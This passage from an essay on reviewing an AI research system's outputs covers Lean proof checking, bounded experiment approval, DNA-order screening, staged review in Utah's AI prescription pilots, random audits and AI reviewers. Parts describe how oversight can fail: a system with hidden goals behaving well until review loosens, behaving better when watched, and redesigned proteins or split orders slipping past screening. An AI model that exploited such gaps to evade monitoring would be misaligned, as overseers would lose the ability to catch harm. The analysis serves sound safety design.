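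The remaining 5,600 lines matter because the kernel can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Buzzard illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The Lean version uses a number type that includes zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a solution and the statement is false. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any proof of it.

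A statement can also be wrong in a way that makes it easier to prove. If Axiom's definitions left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would fail. But if a definition were too loose and admitted extra groups, the theorem would be weaker than mathematicians intended and could still be proved. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional ones that belong to no infinite family. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct, but it is better evidence that no groups are missing than that no extra ones were admitted.

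Readers can also overestimate what a Lean file covers. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 (13%) where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

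Such a mismatch could corrupt a Scientist AI's data. Contextualization labels proven statements as facts, so if the Scaffold recorded the conjecture as proven when Lean had checked only the corollary, the Predictor would treat an unchecked claim as certain. Somebody has to compare the formal statement with the sentence that enters the dataset.

Running the checker takes computing resources too. Anthropic reports that its Claude model wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to check them, so he had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a bug in its kernel, so even a successful check leaves a small chance of error.

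Checking that a proof is correct doesn't establish whether anyone should use the result. A correct proof that a certain attack breaks a widely used cipher could do enormous damage. A proof that a program never heats a reactor above 80 degrees is helpful only if 80 degrees is a safe limit, which a chemist has to decide.

### Approving a class of experiments once

A reviewer can approve a set of limits and let the system run any experiment within them. The limits might cover materials, quantities, temperatures, total spending and which other computers the system can contact. This can save more time than any other arrangement. GPT-5's trial at Ginkgo tested 29,527 mixtures. A team checking 20 a day would have needed about four years to approve them individually.

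The trial took this approach by having a program check each design against fixed limits. Two flawed plates still got through, so the program needs as careful a review as the limits. Aspuru-Guzik's chemistry study used a similar arrangement.

The reviewer no longer sees each combination. Fifty approved ingredients make 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 sets of three, and two ingredients that are safe separately may not be safe together. Household bleach and ammonia, for example, react to produce toxic gas. Nobody can assess every combination, so the limits should keep the worst one tolerable. Toxic gas from a drop of liquid in a ventilated cabinet is a much smaller problem than the same gas from a litre. The total also needs a limit, since 1,000 permitted one-millilitre reactions add up to a litre.

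Limits on materials do not restrict what the system learns. A series of individually harmless tests could show how to make a poison more stable, so the reviewer has to approve the purpose of the experiments as well as the materials.

Utah has used the same idea in law. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company Nolla Health can use AI for 12 months to prescribe acne treatments, but only as its approved proposal describes. Any change to the proposal needs a written amendment that all parties sign. The company also can't use its terms of service to exclude liability for medical harm from the AI's outputs, so it has a reason to stay well inside the limits.

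ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the AI can select only preapproved treatments applied to the skin, not oral medicines, and that the pilot does not cover severe acne. These limits rule out most of the worst mistakes without requiring a doctor to read anything, but not all, since doctors generally avoid some acne creams during pregnancy.

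### Screening DNA orders

In biology, orders for synthetic DNA provide an additional checkpoint. Many suppliers compare each sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and check who the customer is. If software finds a worrying match, an expert examines the order. Companies in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, have agreed to common rules for this screening. The check is useful for a closed loop because it happens outside the laboratory, where an operator in a hurry can't switch it off.

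Screening software works best on known threats. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that their sequences looked different but the proteins might still work. Screening programs missed many of the redesigned sequences. After an update, the programs caught an average of 97% of those that seemed most likely to work.

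A 3% miss rate is low for a single order, but if a system submitted 100 variants, each with an independent 3% chance of passing, at least one would pass about 95% of the time. Suppliers would be more likely to catch this if they treated a series of rejected orders as a warning about the customer. A buyer could get around that by spreading orders among several companies or using one that doesn't screen, so the laboratory's own limits should name the permitted suppliers.

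### Loosening review in stages

Staged review reduces oversight only as a system's results justify it. The acne pilot that Utah authorised in October 2026 takes this approach. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two doctors independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, up to the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month and every case with a side effect or an escalation. ASCO AI in Oncology gives a tighter schedule, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third.

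If 10,000 patients each received one prescription, the schedule in ABC News would require about 1,550 individual reviews, not counting reviews of side effects and escalations. That is about 85% fewer than one review per patient. The company needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state to reach each new stage. The first stage must also last at least four weeks, and the second at least eight.

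Finding no harmful cases among 500 patients would be reassuring, but the harm rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. The table gives the chance that a system with a given harm rate would produce no harmful cases in each number of patients.

| True rate of harm | No harmful case in 100 patients | No harmful case in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 200 | 61% | 8% |
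| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

The test would therefore almost certainly stop a system that harmed 1 patient in 100, but would probably pass one that harmed 1 in 1,000. This may be acceptable for mild acne, because a patient who gets a rash can stop using the cream. The same evidence would be far too weak for a laboratory where 1 experiment in 1,000 could release a pathogen.

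The agreement target is harder to meet by luck. If doctors would agree with only 90% of an AI's prescriptions in the long run, the AI would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95% on its first 100. But agreement depends heavily on how a company measures it. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that Doctronic's recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases before its refill pilot, compared with 91% in the pilot itself. Nolla Health reports more than 96% from before its own pilot. A similar eight-point fall would leave it at about 88%, below its target.

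The refill pilot also shows how reviewing fewer cases weakens later evidence. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan for doctors to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If none of those 1,250 cases were harmful, the harm rate would probably be below about 0.24%. Fierce Healthcare reports instead that the second phase will sample 10% of cases. If that meant 100 of the next 1,000 patients, doctors would review only 350 cases in total. If none of those were harmful, the upper limit on the harm rate would be about 0.86%, more than three times as high.

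In April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which had learned of the refill pilot only after it went live, called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026) replied that it looked forward to involving the board more in vetting and oversight. A laboratory could avoid a similar dispute by agreeing with its safety committee in advance on what evidence would justify each stage and what would send the system back to an earlier one.

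Staged review assumes that the system will keep behaving as it did at the start. A new version of the Predictor, a new type of experiment or a different group of patients weakens that assumption, so the count should start again after a major change. A system with hidden goals would be a more serious problem, because it could behave well until the reviewers stopped approving each output. A perfect record in the first stage would then be almost no evidence of how the system would behave in the last.

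### Auditing a sample

An operator that releases everything and has people check 5% at random saves 95% of the review time. If 20 outputs contain independent faults, a 5% sample has a 64% chance of including at least one of them:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

If only one output is faulty, the chance is 5%. Sampling is therefore good at detecting recurring faults but bad at finding a rare disaster. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20 faults, an operator would need to sample about 14% of outputs. For the same chance of finding a single fault, the operator would need to sample 95%, which saves reviewers almost no work.

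These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they recognise 70% of them, the chance of finding at least one of the 20 falls from 64% to 51%, and the chance of finding a single fault falls to 3.5%.

Suppose a system releases 200 outputs a day, 1 in 100 of them is faulty, and reviewers read ten a day. They will come across a faulty one every ten days on average, by which time the system will have released about 20 faulty outputs. The team can still correct these if they are database entries, but if they are instructions that robots have already followed, the team can only learn from the audit what happened.

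Random audits work best as a check on another method of choosing what to review. If people read only the outputs that the Guardrail flags, auditing a random sample of the rest is the only direct way to learn what it misses. The acne pilot's final stage combines random audits with a review of every reported side effect. These reports can reveal problems that a small sample would miss, but only after a patient has been harmed and has noticed.

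The system must have no way to predict which outputs people will read, so the operator should choose which ones to review after the system has produced them. This protects against a Predictor that behaves better under observation, but not against one that needs only one harmful output to achieve its goal. At a 5% audit rate, that output would have a 95% chance of escaping review.

### Other AI systems as reviewers

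An AI reviewer can read every output at little cost, so outputs barely have to wait for review. Tau Ceti, the library of formal mathematics that contains Axiom's statement, already uses AI this way. According to Lean, people direct the work through roadmaps, AI contributors write and review the code, and the kernel checks the proofs. The kernel can't catch a definition that fails to match its intended meaning, so the AI reviewers are responsible for catching these mismatches, where their judgment is hardest to verify.

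AI graders seem to be more reliable when their task is more precise. For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), doctors wrote specific criteria for judging answers to medical questions. When the company's GPT-4.1 model applied those criteria, it agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. Agreement was much weaker in the study of 6,749 scientists described earlier, where the questions were broader.

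Finding an unknown mistake in a whole paper is harder still. In 2025 Guijin Son and colleagues tested AI models on 83 scientific papers containing 91 known errors, all serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of them. Only about 6% of the errors it reported were known ones, so a reviewer would have had to check about 16 reports for each known error, though some of the other reports may have identified real errors that nobody had recorded. Models have improved a lot since then, so current ones can probably find more.

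A program can also agree with experts often and still be useless as a reviewer. If 99 of every 100 outputs are harmless, a program that approves everything will agree with a perfect expert 99% of the time and catch none of the dangerous ones. The catch rate on the Predictor's own dangerous outputs is what matters, as it is for human reviewers.

Adding more AI reviewers helps less if they make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Suppose three AI reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only 0.8%. If half of each reviewer's misses are shared by all three, all three will miss about 10%, and adding more reviewers of the same kind won't bring that below 10%.

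Reviewers trained on different data, or with access to different measurements, should share fewer errors. Giving a person the final decision also helps if the AI points to something specific. A chemist can quickly check a claim that line 40 uses grams instead of milligrams, but may accept a general verdict that the experiment looks safe without checking it, because of the automation bias described earlier.

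### Matching the arrangement to the access

The choice among these arrangements depends mostly on whether people can reverse the harm and how easily a computer can check the result. Audits and staged review rely heavily on harm being reversible, because they let some of it happen before anyone responds. Proofs need a property that somebody can state exactly, which is common in mathematics and programming but rare in biology.

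| Arrangement | If harm is irreversible | If a computer can't check results cheaply | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by predicted harm | Risky without a separate source of risk scores | Still works | Code and laboratories |
| Machine-checked proof | Strong, but only for the property stated | Usually unavailable | Code |
| Approval of a bounded class | Strong if the worst permitted case is tolerable | Still works if software can enforce the limits | All three kinds of access |
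| Staged review | Weak against rare harms | Works, but evidence builds up slowly | Repeated, reversible tasks |
| Random audit | Weak | Works, but each audit is expensive | Simulators |
| AI reviewers | Too uncertain without another check | Less reliable | Code and first readings |

A bounded class takes almost no effort to enforce when a simulator accepts only numbers, because the interface can enforce the limits. The operator could let millions of runs go ahead, audit a few for false results that look excellent, and have a person review the best candidates before anyone makes them. A mistake in a single run wastes little besides computing time. Simulations of toxins or pathogens are an exception, since their results can be dangerous as soon as someone reads them.

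AI-generated code should run under tighter limits, starting with an isolated computer that has no network access. Buzzard ran Anthropic's Lean files in isolation because AI-generated code could in theory delete all the files on his machine. On the isolated computer, automatic tests and AI reviewers can check most programs, and proofs can cover the few most important properties, such as that a program never writes to a certain folder. A person should approve any program before it runs outside that computer, where its effects may be irreversible.

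Checks that take little reviewer time help least in laboratories. The most suitable arrangement there is to let experiments run without individual approval if they use small quantities, approved suppliers and physical cut-offs, and to require individual approval for all others. Suppose 190 of 200 proposed experiments a day meet these conditions. A team that can do 20 checks a day could approve the other ten individually and audit six of the 190, and the average time in review would be about a quarter of a day.

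That schedule works only if the class stays narrow enough that a mistake inside it is tolerable. An operator under pressure could shorten the queue by widening the limits, and each new ingredient might look reasonable on its own. Experiments with dangerous pathogens or large amounts of explosive material should stay outside the class no matter how good the system's record is, because a few hundred safe experiments cannot rule out a rare accident that nobody could undo.
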